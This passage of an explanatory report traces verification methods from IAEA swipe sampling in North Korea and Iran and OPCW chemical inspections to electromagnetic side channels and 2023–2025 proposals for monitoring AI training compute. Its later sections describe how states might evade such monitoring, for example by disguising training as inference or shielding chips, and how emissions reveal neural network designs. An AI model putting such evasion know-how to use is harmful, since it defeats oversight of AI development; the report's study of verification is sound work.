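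t ≈ 14.35 years × log₂(1 + A/P)

where A is the number of americium-241 atoms and P the number of plutonium-241 atoms still left. A ratio of 0.10 means that someone purified the plutonium about two years ago, and 0.15 means nearly three.

The analysts found several dates among the samples, which pointed to separate plutonium separation campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, every sample should have given roughly the same date. The mixture of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors. The analysts could not tell from the traces how much undeclared plutonium there was. It might have been a few more grams or enough for a bomb.

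To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites that American satellite photographs suggested held waste from the plant. In February 1993 it formally requested a special inspection, which its agreements allow when ordinary visits are not enough to resolve a question. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and in March announced it would leave the NPT. It later suspended its withdrawal, but in 1994 it destroyed the best remaining evidence of the reactor's history by unloading the fuel without letting inspectors take the measurements that could have shown how long the rods had been inside.

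### Swipe samples and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors had found the decisive evidence in dust, so the IAEA set out to make sampling it routine. In 1993 it began Programme 93+2, a reform intended to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities* describes field trials of environmental sampling at nuclear plants in several countries in 1993 and 1994.

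In the standard method, an inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a wall, floor or machine, seals it in a bag and sends it to a laboratory. Plants that handle uranium shed microscopic particles, which settle on surfaces and are hard to remove with ordinary cleaning. A particle of uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across weighs only a few trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, which is plenty for measuring the share of uranium-235. If a site has declared only natural uranium, it needs to explain a particle enriched to 20%.

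Swipe samples are useful only if inspectors can get into the right room. In May 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to accept. States that accept it must declare more, including research and the manufacture of important equipment, and must let inspectors visit places outside the main nuclear sites at short notice. The IAEA can draw its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use only if the state has accepted both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol.

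### Iran, 2002 to 2009

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz that turned out to be a centrifuge plant. Centrifuges spin uranium in gas form, so that the heavier atoms drift outwards and the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed the machines without testing them on nuclear material.

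Inspectors asked to take swipe samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran where Iran had worked on centrifuges. Iran delayed the sampling until August 2003 and had extensively renovated the building by then. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not fit Iran's account. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1999 and 2002.

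Other particles were harder to interpret. At Natanz, inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium, which could have meant that Iran had secretly made some. Iran said the particles had come in on second-hand centrifuge parts bought abroad. To test this claim, the IAEA needed parts from Pakistan, where the design had come from, so that it could compare the particles on them with those from Iran. It obtained the parts, and in 2005 it concluded that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for most of the contamination.

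Intelligence work uncovered the enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, French and British leaders announced that their governments had known of the site for some time. As had happened repeatedly since 2002, somebody had to tell the inspectors where to look before swipe samples could show anything. Later samples from other undeclared Iranian sites also contained uranium, and The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024) reported that Iran had still not explained the traces at two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin.

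### Why inspectors do not search the air for hidden plants

A reprocessing plant has a much clearer signature than a centrifuge plant. Nuclear fission creates krypton-85, a radioactive gas that stays in the fuel until the fuel is cut open and dissolved. Like xenon, krypton is hard to trap and can drift a long way. Kalinowski, Sartorius and colleagues (2004), in *Conclusions on plutonium separation from atmospheric krypton-85*, call it the best indicator of secret plutonium separation for wide-area monitoring. They tested this with weekly air samples collected between 1985 and 1988 at five distances from a German reprocessing plant, and calculated the detection and false-alarm rates at each distance.

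Krypton-85 left in the air by past reprocessing makes new releases harder to detect. It has a half-life of 10.7 years, compared with 5.2 days for the xenon-133 that test-ban stations monitor (Schöppner, Walker and Glaser, 2015). Xenon-133 released by medical isotope production a month ago has mostly decayed, but about half of the krypton-85 that reprocessing plants released in 2015 is still in the air. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that more than seventy years of reprocessing have left too high a background for krypton-85 to be of much use in finding small hidden plants from a distance. For known plants, it recommends on-site inspections and instruments, with air samples as an extra check.

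The weather adds to the uncertainty, and it largely determined the detection rate in *A performance estimate for the detection of undeclared nuclear-fuel reprocessing* (2008), which used the Tokai plant as its example. Prospects for detection are better in a region with few plants. *Detecting Clandestine Reprocessing Activities in the Middle East* (2018) suggests that one or a few fixed stations could monitor a known plant, such as Israel's at Dimona, and that random air sampling, perhaps with drones, might find an unknown one.

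Air sampling is much less useful for detecting centrifuge plants. Centrifuges hold only a little gas, at low pressure, so a small leak usually draws air in instead of letting uranium out. Any gas that escapes reacts with moisture and settles mostly near the building. Centrifuges also need only about a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion process used for the same enrichment, so a small plant's power supply and heat do not stand out.

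The Additional Protocol allows wide-area sampling only once the IAEA's board has approved the method and its procedures, which the board has never done. A sampling network would be expensive, and it might find a reprocessing plant in good weather but would probably miss a centrifuge plant. That is difficult to justify when a swipe taken inside a suspect building can be far more conclusive.

### Iran since 2021

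Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed the cameras that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. In September 2025 the IAEA reported that, as a result, it had lost continuity of knowledge about how many centrifuges Iran had made and would not be able to restore it (IAEA, 2025). Centrifuges are easier to move than a reactor, and inspectors who find an empty workshop cannot tell how many were taken from it.

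The gap in inspections of Iran's uranium began in June 2025. On June 12, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations over the undeclared sites, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff.

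According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium when the bombing began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg. This more highly enriched material amounts to roughly ten significant quantities and, according to an IAEA table, could be made into bomb parts in one to three weeks. The agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. In November 2025 PBS News quoted the agency's warning that after five months without access, verification was "long overdue".

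Satellite pictures have been a poor substitute for inspections. In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that it had seen regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The agency could not tell from the pictures whether any of the vehicles had carried uranium away. Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable and practically impossible. The IAEA replied that no circumstances allow a state to suspend its safeguards agreement. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station in June, but over the following months Iran did not allow them into any nuclear facility, according to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States.

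The board's statute requires it to report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the board delayed for fifteen months in the hope that Iran would cooperate. In September 2026 it voted 23 to three to report the breach, with China, Russia and Niger against. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that punishment was unlikely, because Russia and China can veto it.

In mid-November, the IAEA still did not know exactly where Iran's new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant, but inspectors had never seen it. On 19 November, Western governments again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

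If inspectors return, they can weigh whatever uranium Iran shows them and compare it with the declared 2025 figure to calculate how much is missing. A shortfall would have at least two possible explanations, because some of the material may be under rubble and some may have been removed by truck.

### Why chemical weapons plants look like other plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its members comply. In July 2023, states finished destroying the stockpiles they had declared. Inspectors now spend much of their time at ordinary chemical factories.

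From a distance, a plant that makes a chemical weapon looks much like one that makes pesticides or medicines. It uses similar vessels, pipes and filters, and may buy some of the same ingredients. Some chemical weapons also have lawful uses. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, and industry now makes it in large amounts for plastics. Chemical agents are not radioactive, so they have no equivalent of krypton-85, which comes only from nuclear fission. Any vapour that escapes soon thins out or breaks down, and a satellite picture cannot show what is in the tanks.

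The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. States declare plants that make or use listed chemicals above set amounts, and inspectors visit to check that the equipment, records and products match the declarations.

### Sampling without exposing trade secrets

Inspectors can bring a portable laboratory, whose main instrument is a gas chromatograph joined to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates a mixture by sending it as vapour through a long, narrow tube. The spectrometer then breaks the separated molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Each compound produces a characteristic pattern of fragments, which software compares with a library of known patterns.

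Companies worry that the same analysis would reveal their recipes. The OPCW can therefore limit the library to chemicals relevant to the convention, including the substances they break down into. The software then shows inspectors only the matches. But such a search can miss a weapon that is not in the library. The convention's schedules did not include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020, two years after one was used in an attack in Salisbury, England.

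If the result on site is unclear, the OPCW can send parts of the sample to at least two approved laboratories, together with harmless samples and others of known composition. This guards against mistakes and dishonesty at any one laboratory. An OPCW paper written about five years after the convention took effect found that sampling had played a smaller part than the negotiators had expected. Inspectors routinely used it at destruction plants, to confirm that the chemical entering the process was the declared one.

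The convention also limits what inspectors may see. Under managed access, the inspected state can cover sensitive equipment, remove papers unrelated to chemical weapons and log off computers. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random instead of entering all of them. Because the inspectors choose, the state cannot know in advance which rooms they will skip. If it keeps them out of a place, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means. Physicists have since extended the idea to devices that measure a secret object and show the inspector only whether it passes.

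### The inspections nobody has requested

Any member of the convention can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state cannot refuse. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls these inspections a key element of the convention's verification system. The negotiators of 1958 had split over whether each inspection should need a vote. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The team must reach the site's perimeter within 36 hours of arriving in the country and get inside within 108 hours, subject to managed access.

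No state has ever used this right. An accuser would have to give reasons, which might expose its spies or satellites. If the inspectors found nothing, perhaps because they arrived too late, the accused state could claim innocence. The accuser might also be challenged in return or accused of abusing the procedure.

Governments also have gentler options. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the OPCW had resolved a range of shortcomings through measures such as informal clarification and technical help. Even chemical attacks in Syria did not lead to a challenge inspection, and the OPCW investigated them through special missions instead. One attack, on the town of Douma in April 2018, killed about 43 people, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020), whose subtitle calls such a request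 "uncharted territory".

The possibility of a challenge could still deter some cheating. But a government planning to cheat can also see that nobody has made a request in almost thirty years.

### Chemical traces in Sudan and Syria

In August 1998 American missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. US officials said that soil collected secretly near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Sudan denied making weapons, and chemists argued over whether the substance could have had an innocent source. The dispute was never settled. Outsiders had no share of the sample to test, and Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had made no declaration to check the result against.

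Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons material. Inspectors later took samples at a military research site and found traces of chemicals used to make nerve agents. The amounts were tiny, as they had been in Sudan, but this time the government had to explain why its declaration had left the chemicals out. It amended the declaration repeatedly, and the OPCW still had unanswered questions when the government fell in December 2024. North Korea had faced the same difficulty in 1992, when inspectors used specks of plutonium to disprove its claim that it had separated plutonium only once. They could not tell from the specks how much it had made.

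## How computers leak information through power and electromagnetic fields

Computers leave accidental traces of their work, much as nuclear plants do. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Telephone's laboratories was testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages for the US Army and Navy. An oscilloscope some distance away in the same lab showed a spike at every step the machine took. The researcher examined the spikes and found that they revealed the unencrypted message.

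For decades afterwards, most people who studied such leaks wanted to steal secrets or protect them. Researchers did not take the leaks seriously as a way to check what a computer was doing until the 2010s.

### Cipher machines

According to NSA's *TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US agency that protects government codes, the Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such faint signals outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers therefore set up their equipment in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet (24 metres) from a Signal Corps cipher centre. They recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text that the centre had been processing. They did not need to break the code, because the machine's signals revealed the message while it was being encrypted.

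Bell suggested shielding the machine, filtering its power and signal lines, or masking its signals with others. A shielded and filtered version proved hard to cool and maintain, so the Signal Corps turned it down and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each centre. The military forgot the problem after the war, but the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 with the same type of machine and read text a quarter of a mile down the signal line. New rules then required intelligence sites to control 200 feet in every direction, run at least ten teletypewriters at once to confuse an eavesdropper, or get a waiver. Officials chose 200 feet without measurements, because they thought it was the largest zone most stations could maintain.

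Every other cipher machine that the government's engineers tested radiated too. In machines with rotors, the voltage on the power line varied with the number of rotors moving, an early example of a power signature. The engineers modified teletypewriters to produce one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike depended on the character, and analysts could still read it quickly.

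### Screens and smart cards

In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed in *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units* that an ordinary television set could be enough to eavesdrop on a computer screen. People outside government who knew of such eavesdropping had assumed that it took professional skill and sophisticated equipment. Computer screens of the time drew their picture line by line, using a signal amplified to several hundred volts. The radiation from this signal resembled a television broadcast so closely that a nearby set could display a copy of the screen.

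Van Eck got a clear picture about 50 metres from terminals in plastic cases and about 10 metres from those in metal ones. He estimated that a better antenna and favourable conditions might extend the range to 1 kilometre for plastic and 200 metres for metal. All the terminals he tested met the proposed limits on radio interference, which were meant to protect broadcasts, not confidential information. The Dutch radio authority had already received complaints from people whose sets were picking up information from a nearby travel agency.

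In June 1998, Cryptography Research announced in *Differential Power Analysis* that it could learn secret encryption keys from the power consumption of devices such as smart cards. Designers had often assumed that an attacker would see only a chip's inputs and outputs. In an interview with GCN (2008), Paul Kocher, who helped develop the technique, compared it to listening to the clicks of a safe.

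Some of the leakage was visible to the naked eye. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, in *Differential Power Analysis*, printed a power recording from a smart card in which all 16 rounds of a standard cipher stood out. Other traces were far too faint to see in any single recording. One bit of data changed the card's current by about 40 microamperes, several times less than the ordinary variation at that moment. The solution was to average many recordings:

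noise left after averaging ≈ noise in one recording / √(number of recordings)

Averaging ten thousand recordings reduces random noise a hundredfold and leaves the part of the signal that depends on the data intact. Kocher and colleagues extracted cryptographic keys from almost 50 products this way. They found that shielding and added noise generally force an attacker to collect more recordings but don't remove the leak completely, although heavy shielding can make the attack impractical.

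### What leaks from a GPU

A GPU performs thousands of calculations at once, which hides the trace of any one of them. The overall structure of the work is easier to see. The chip runs a neural network's layers in order and finishes each step before it starts the next, and its power draw drops briefly between steps.

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues recorded these changes with a $3 magnetic sensor placed within millimetres of a GPU's power cable. They trained a classifier on recordings from known networks, then tested it on 64 networks it had not seen. It recovered the exact sequence of steps in 40 of them. Across all 64, its output needed an average of about 12 corrections per 100 steps. The researchers also estimated settings such as the size of each layer, with 96–97% accuracy for the layers commonly used in image recognition. The signal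 varied with the kind of operation the chip was performing but not visibly with the numbers it was multiplying, so it revealed a network's design but not its parameters.

Accuracy depended on whether the classifier had been trained on the same or a similar GPU model. A classifier trained on one GTX 1080 graphics card worked almost as well on another card of the same model in a different computer. When Maia and colleagues tested it on GPU models missing from its training data, accuracy ranged from 61% for the oldest card to 94% for one with closely related models in the data. Background programs running on the same chip also reduced accuracy, which fell below 50% once they were using nearly half of the chip's capacity.

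In February 2026, a team from China, Singapore and South Korea extended the range from millimetres to metres (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Peering Inside the Black-Box*). They picked up radio waves from five models of consumer GPU. Components such as the memory clock emit these waves constantly, and the waves' strength varies as the chip reads and writes data, much as an AM radio signal's varies with the sound it carries. The team's system labelled the layers of 260 neural network designs it had not seen before with 97.6% accuracy, and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy.

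The system labelled more than 86% of the signal correctly at five metres, but only 42.3% at seven. Xiao and colleagues put the working distance at six metres and reported a preliminary test at more than ten metres with a larger antenna. Wood, glass and concrete walls made little difference, but a busy Wi-Fi router one metre from the computer cut accuracy on layers from 97.1% to 88.4%. Accuracy averaged only about 70% when the researchers trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another.

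Recovering the parameters themselves is much harder. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered those of a small image-recognition network by holding a probe directly over the bare chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a GPU module for robots and similar devices. They then tried a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on a powerful consumer graphics card, with an antenna one metre away behind glass. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring parameters and had to find only the eighth, which left 5,106 possible values. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked near the top of these candidates. The model has more than a billion parameters, and they describe exploiting the leak at this distance as "not yet practical".

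One of their simpler results matters more for oversight. Generating each token takes one forward pass, and the passes stood out clearly enough in the antenna's signal that the researchers could count them in tests with one to five tokens. Such a signal could help a verifier count tokens, which a power meter cannot do. The method would have to work on a busy accelerator serving many users, which is much harder than counting up to five tokens in a laboratory.

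All three GPU studies looked at inference. Maia and colleagues thought their method might work during training if someone first removed the signals of the backward pass, but a verifier would want to keep those signals. In one respect, a verifier's task is easier than a thief's, because the verifier only needs to know whether the chip is training, not how each layer is designed. These attacks show that GPUs leak a lot of information, but they also give operators a reason to keep sensors away, since a recording that reveals training might also reveal trade secrets.

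### From theft to oversight

In 2015 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to use leakage for defence. According to DARPA's *LADS*, a separate monitor would confirm which software a device was running from its electromagnetic emissions, sound, power use or heat. The programme concentrated on small devices with little capacity to run their own security software. It cost $36 million, and OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity* (2016) quoted its manager, Angelos Keromytis, as saying that malware had no way to "directly reach through air" and affect the monitor. A verifier who distrusts an operator's software has the same reason to measure from outside the computer.

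One of the programme's projects ran from 2016 to 2020 at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Northrop Grumman, a defence company. *Computational Activity Monitoring by Externally Leveraging Involuntary Analog Signals (CAMELIA)* (Zajic, Prvulovic and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting system, which monitors computation in embedded devices, phones, laptops and servers through their electromagnetic emissions. The researchers also designed antennas for longer range and studied what happens when several processor cores are active at once, which is a small version of the problem a data centre poses.

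Supercomputer centres wanted to detect misuse of their shared research machines, because some users had run programs for personal gain. A power meter can monitor programs without slowing the machine down, unlike software that logs every action. *Application Power Signature Analysis* (2014) examined 88 power recordings from four systems and found that basic statistics distinguished scientific programs surprisingly well.

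*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) applied the idea to detecting misuse. Between 2015 and 2017, Copos and Peisert identified programs from the power draw of a supercomputer rack at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Berkeley Lab now offers the technology to others and considers it relevant to large data centres such as those of Amazon and Google. A later project, *Recognizing HPC Workloads*, used power readings to help a scheduler decide which jobs to run together. Both projects considered only one job at a time.

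This kind of monitoring is closer to what an AI verifier would do than any of the attacks, because it measures a whole rack to determine whether the work is of a permitted kind. But a supercomputer centre owns both the machine and the meter, and it can record permitted programs in advance. An outside verifier would have to negotiate for access to the machine, the meter and the recordings.

Cryptocurrency mining is an even closer parallel, because it can be a forbidden use of GPUs that draws a lot of power. Criminals sometimes install mining software on other people's computers, and the owners pay for the electricity. In 2023 Rui Xiao and several of the colleagues who later worked on the six-metre study presented MagTracer, a system that detects such mining from a GPU's magnetic field. Gargiulo and Kulp cite it as a precedent for their measurements of AI workloads. Mining is probably easier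 to detect than AI training, because a miner repeats one short, fixed calculation for hours, while a training detector has to recognise models of many designs and sizes.

### Distance, shielding and many chips

Physicists distinguish between the near field, which stays close to its source and fades quickly, and the far field, which travels away as radio waves. A clamp on a power cable measures the near field. Two neighbouring wires carrying equal currents in opposite directions produce a field of about

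B ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷ × I × d / r²

where B is the field in tesla, I the current in amperes, d the gap between the wires in metres and r the distance from them in metres. For 50 amperes and a gap of 5 millimetres, the field is about 20 microtesla at 5 centimetres. At 10 metres it is 40,000 times weaker, or about a hundred-thousandth of the Earth's field. The variations that carry information about the work are weaker still, and every other cable in the building adds its own field.

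These variations are also too slow to travel far on their own. Gargiulo and Kulp found most of the pattern from AI work below about 20 kilohertz. A radio wave of that frequency is 15 kilometres long, and a cable about a metre long makes a very poor antenna for it. The pattern can escape as a radio signal only by varying the strength of a higher-frequency emission, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Horvath and colleagues studied an emission with a wavelength of 12 centimetres. A standard formula puts the start of its far field about one centimetre from the chip, though they caution that other parts of the card may be radiating it.

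Radio waves fade more slowly, with their strength halving each time the distance doubles. Averaging many recordings can make up for this, but a signal half as strong needs four times as many recordings. Moving from one metre to one kilometre would take a million times as many, even with nothing in the way. A training run repeats nearly the same step many thousands of times, so a verifier could average over the steps if they were closely aligned. A larger antenna would also help.

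Metal is a more serious obstacle than distance. It cut van Eck's measured range by a factor of five, and Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to eliminate the far-field leak. Operators have ordinary security reasons to install it, especially now that attackers can read a neural network's design through a wall. A treaty that relied on distant antennas would therefore lead to the same kind of dispute as missile-silo shelters did, when one side's normal precaution looked to the other like deliberate concealment.

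Large numbers of chips can hide a signal or strengthen it. If the chips are doing unrelated work, their power fluctuations partly cancel, and the total fluctuation grows only with the square root of their number. A single chip among 10,000 similar ones at the same distance therefore has to be detected against fluctuations about 100 times as large as its own. Chips that share a training run usually work in step, because they have to exchange results before any of them can continue. Their fluctuations then add up, and 10,000 chips in perfect step would produce a total fluctuation about 100 times as large as they would doing unrelated work. A big run might therefore be easier to notice in a building's total power draw than a small one on a few of its chips.

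Radio signals from a group of machines are less predictable. The US rule of 1951 assumed that the signals from ten teletypewriters would mask one another. Van Eck tried to hide a terminal in a group, but this failed because even terminals of the same type radiated most strongly at different frequencies. Maia and colleagues easily isolated the signal from one GPU in a computer that held several, provided that the power cables were more than 7 millimetres apart. Xiao and colleagues left the problem of several GPUs to future work and suggested using more than one antenna. None of these tests resembled a hall containing thousands of identical accelerators in metal racks.

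A sensor at the chip avoids most of these difficulties. One chip dominates the reading, the verifier knows the chip's model, and both sides can make reference recordings beforehand. The 2026 experiments on verifying AI rules put their sensors there for these reasons, but the operator has to grant access. An antenna outside the fence would need no permission, but no public work appears to have identified AI training from outside a data centre by its electromagnetic emissions. The nearest result is from Xiao and colleagues, who tested inference on a consumer GPU from a little over ten metres away.

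Intelligence agencies may be able to do more than researchers have published. According to Interference Technology's *National Security Agency Declassifies Report on TEMPEST*, the NSA declassified its account of the Bell discovery only in April 2008, 65 years later. A secret capability might alert one government to another's training run, but using it as evidence would be awkward because the accuser would have to reveal how it knew.

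## Proposals to monitor AI computing, 2023 to 2025

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out the first detailed scheme for checking how states train AI models. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) It proposed that chips keep records of their own work and that inspectors visit a random sample of them, and it did not rely on emissions. Over the next two years, researchers began to discuss power meters and other sensors as they looked for evidence they could use without trusting an operator's chips or reading its code.

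### Shavit's logs and inspections

Shavit wanted governments to be able to check compliance with rules about the content of training as well as its size. A rule might forbid certain training data or cap a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. Training a harmful model takes the same hardware as training a useful one, and the two may differ only in their code and data. A sensor outside the chip would therefore be little help in telling them apart.

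The scheme therefore starts inside the chip, where the firmware, the chip's built-in low-level software, would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy whichever of the model's parameters were in memory. The operator would keep the copy. The firmware would save a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce, so the operator could not substitute a different copy later.

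The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would have to confirm that this transcript led to the saved parameters. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they would repeat a few short stretches and compare the results. They would use a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection through which secrets could leak. Shavit left the hardest part unsolved, which was how to tell a genuine transcript from a forged one. Nobody had a proven method, and researchers had already fooled the existing tests.

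A state that owns a chip can also attack its firmware. Shavit therefore relied on physical inspection, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are very hard to hide. Inspectors would pick a sample of chips from a directory of chip owners, which governments could compile because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make such chips. They would check each chip's serial number and logs and look for signs of tampering.

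If a share q of all chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, the number of random inspections needed to find at least one of them with probability p is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Shavit's example assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a leading accelerator at the time. A run of about 10^25 FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 105 of them. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95% of those 105 will hold evidence after a month, or about one chip in 100,000 worldwide. A 90% chance of detection would then take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. A run ten times as large would need about a tenth as many inspections.

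Operators also use accelerators for climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit saw "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip was doing this work or training a neural network. The scheme did not solve this problem, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging until someone found a way. The verifier could then vouch only for the chips that the operator allowed it to monitor.

### The case for computing power, and the role of cloud companies

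Girish Sastry and colleagues set out the broader argument for regulating AI through its hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They gave four reasons:

- Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.
- Governments can keep chips away from a user, which is much harder to do with data, algorithms or finished models.
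- Computing power is a quantity that people can measure, report and verify.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips.

Governments could use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI and to influence who gets to build it.

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company can often see what the chips are doing better than a regulator can. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), recommended that these companies classify their customers' work. The companies could do this roughly with data they already collect for billing. For more precision, they could set technical criteria by hand or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. They could then compare the results with customers' declarations. Heim and colleagues cautioned that earlier studies of such methods might not represent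 the largest AI models in commercial use.

This arrangement depends on the cloud company cooperating with its regulator. A state checking on a rival has to assume that the rival's government and the company may be working together to deceive it.

### Classifiers and signatures

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the United States and China might check on each other if each had a large budget for cheating. One goal was to show that a known group of chips was not taking part in a large training run. Inspectors could check this by reading the operator's code, but when international tensions are high, a government might guard that code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart therefore looked at less detailed measurements, such as power draw, the traffic between chips and how busy each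 chip is.

In the classifier approach, the verifier runs many kinds of permitted and forbidden work on its own chips and records the readings. It labels the recordings, trains a classifier on them and applies it to readings from the other state's data centre. The classifier might output a type of work, or only "permitted" or "not permitted". Nobody has to reveal any code.

Scher and Thiergart doubted that such a classifier would work against a determined state. The state's models, software and even chips might differ from those the classifier had learned from, and the state might disguise training as inference. Without measurements to go on, they guessed that disguising training could slow it by about 20%, or double the time or chips needed in an example less favourable to the state. They thought a government might accept either.

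The signature approach uses examples recorded at the site itself. The operator runs its most common permitted work while inspectors read the code to confirm what it is and record the chips' readings, which become the signature of that work. The inspectors then give up their access to the code and compare later readings with the approved signatures. If the readings differ too much from all of the signatures, the inspectors may look at the code again, either to find a violation or to add a signature for a new type of lawful work. Seismologists similarly needed recordings from a test site before they could judge the size of an explosion there.

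A signature might cover, for instance, one version of Meta's Llama 3 answering users on 128 H100s. Scher and Thiergart expected a few popular models to account for much of the world's inference, which would keep the list of signatures short. They also expected a model to give similar readings whether users asked about sport or cybersecurity, so inspectors could record it answering harmless questions without seeing sensitive ones. To limit leaks further, the inspectors might live at the site for a time with little contact with home.

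They named several uncertainties about this approach:

- which readings to take;
- how narrowly to define a type of work, since the same model might give a different signature on 16 chips than on 128;
- whether each type's readings would be distinctive enough and stay consistent over time;
- how to give inspectors enough access to be sure they were seeing the real code, without exposing secrets;
- how much access inspectors should get after an alarm, and how often.

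How a type of work is defined matters most for false alarms. If the signatures are narrow, every software update could trigger another inspection, but broader signatures leave more room for forbidden work. A laboratory that tries new programs every week would be especially hard to monitor this way.

Scher and Thiergart nevertheless rated the approach as highly feasible within two years. They were optimistic partly because earlier researchers, including Copos and Peisert at Berkeley, had recognised programs by their power draw. But they acknowledged that none of those researchers had tested a classifier against a state trying to fool it. Researchers tested both approaches on AI chips in 2026.

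They had more confidence in a physical restriction. An operator could divide its chips into groups of about 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. Inference only requires moving text in and out of a group, which takes about 85 kilobytes per second for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model. Groups that train a model of that size together have to exchange gradients, which takes about 131 gigabytes per second, 1.5 million times as much. Known techniques might cut this traffic 10,000-fold, to about 13 megabytes per second, but a cap of 125 kilobytes per second would still make training about 100 times too slow.

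Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But the cap on connection speed might also stop the chips from generating images or video, and better techniques for training over slow connections would make the cap less effective. Loading the model through a capped connection would take about 75 days, so the operator would need occasional periods of fast access.

### Six layers of verification

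Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, tried to fit these ideas into one system. Several of them worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and they drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They limited the system to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish four things:

- the operator really did the work it declared;
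- that work complies with the rules;
- no known site is doing large amounts of undeclared work;
- no large groups of chips are hidden elsewhere.

They developed this list from the IAEA's distinction between a correct declaration and a complete one, which the agency had learned to take seriously in Iraq in 1991. They then described six largely independent "layers", each of which could in principle establish all four points alone:

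| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's work | The verifier may not trust the chip's maker, and flaws may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic fields | Several technical problems have no solution yet |
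| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | Loyal staff may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in employees' answers | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors in the third row help establish only one of the four points, that no large undeclared work is happening at known sites. For the rest of that layer, the verifier would repeat parts of the declared work on trusted chips, test the declared models on those chips, and track accelerators from the factory to their destruction.

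### What the analogue sensors would measure

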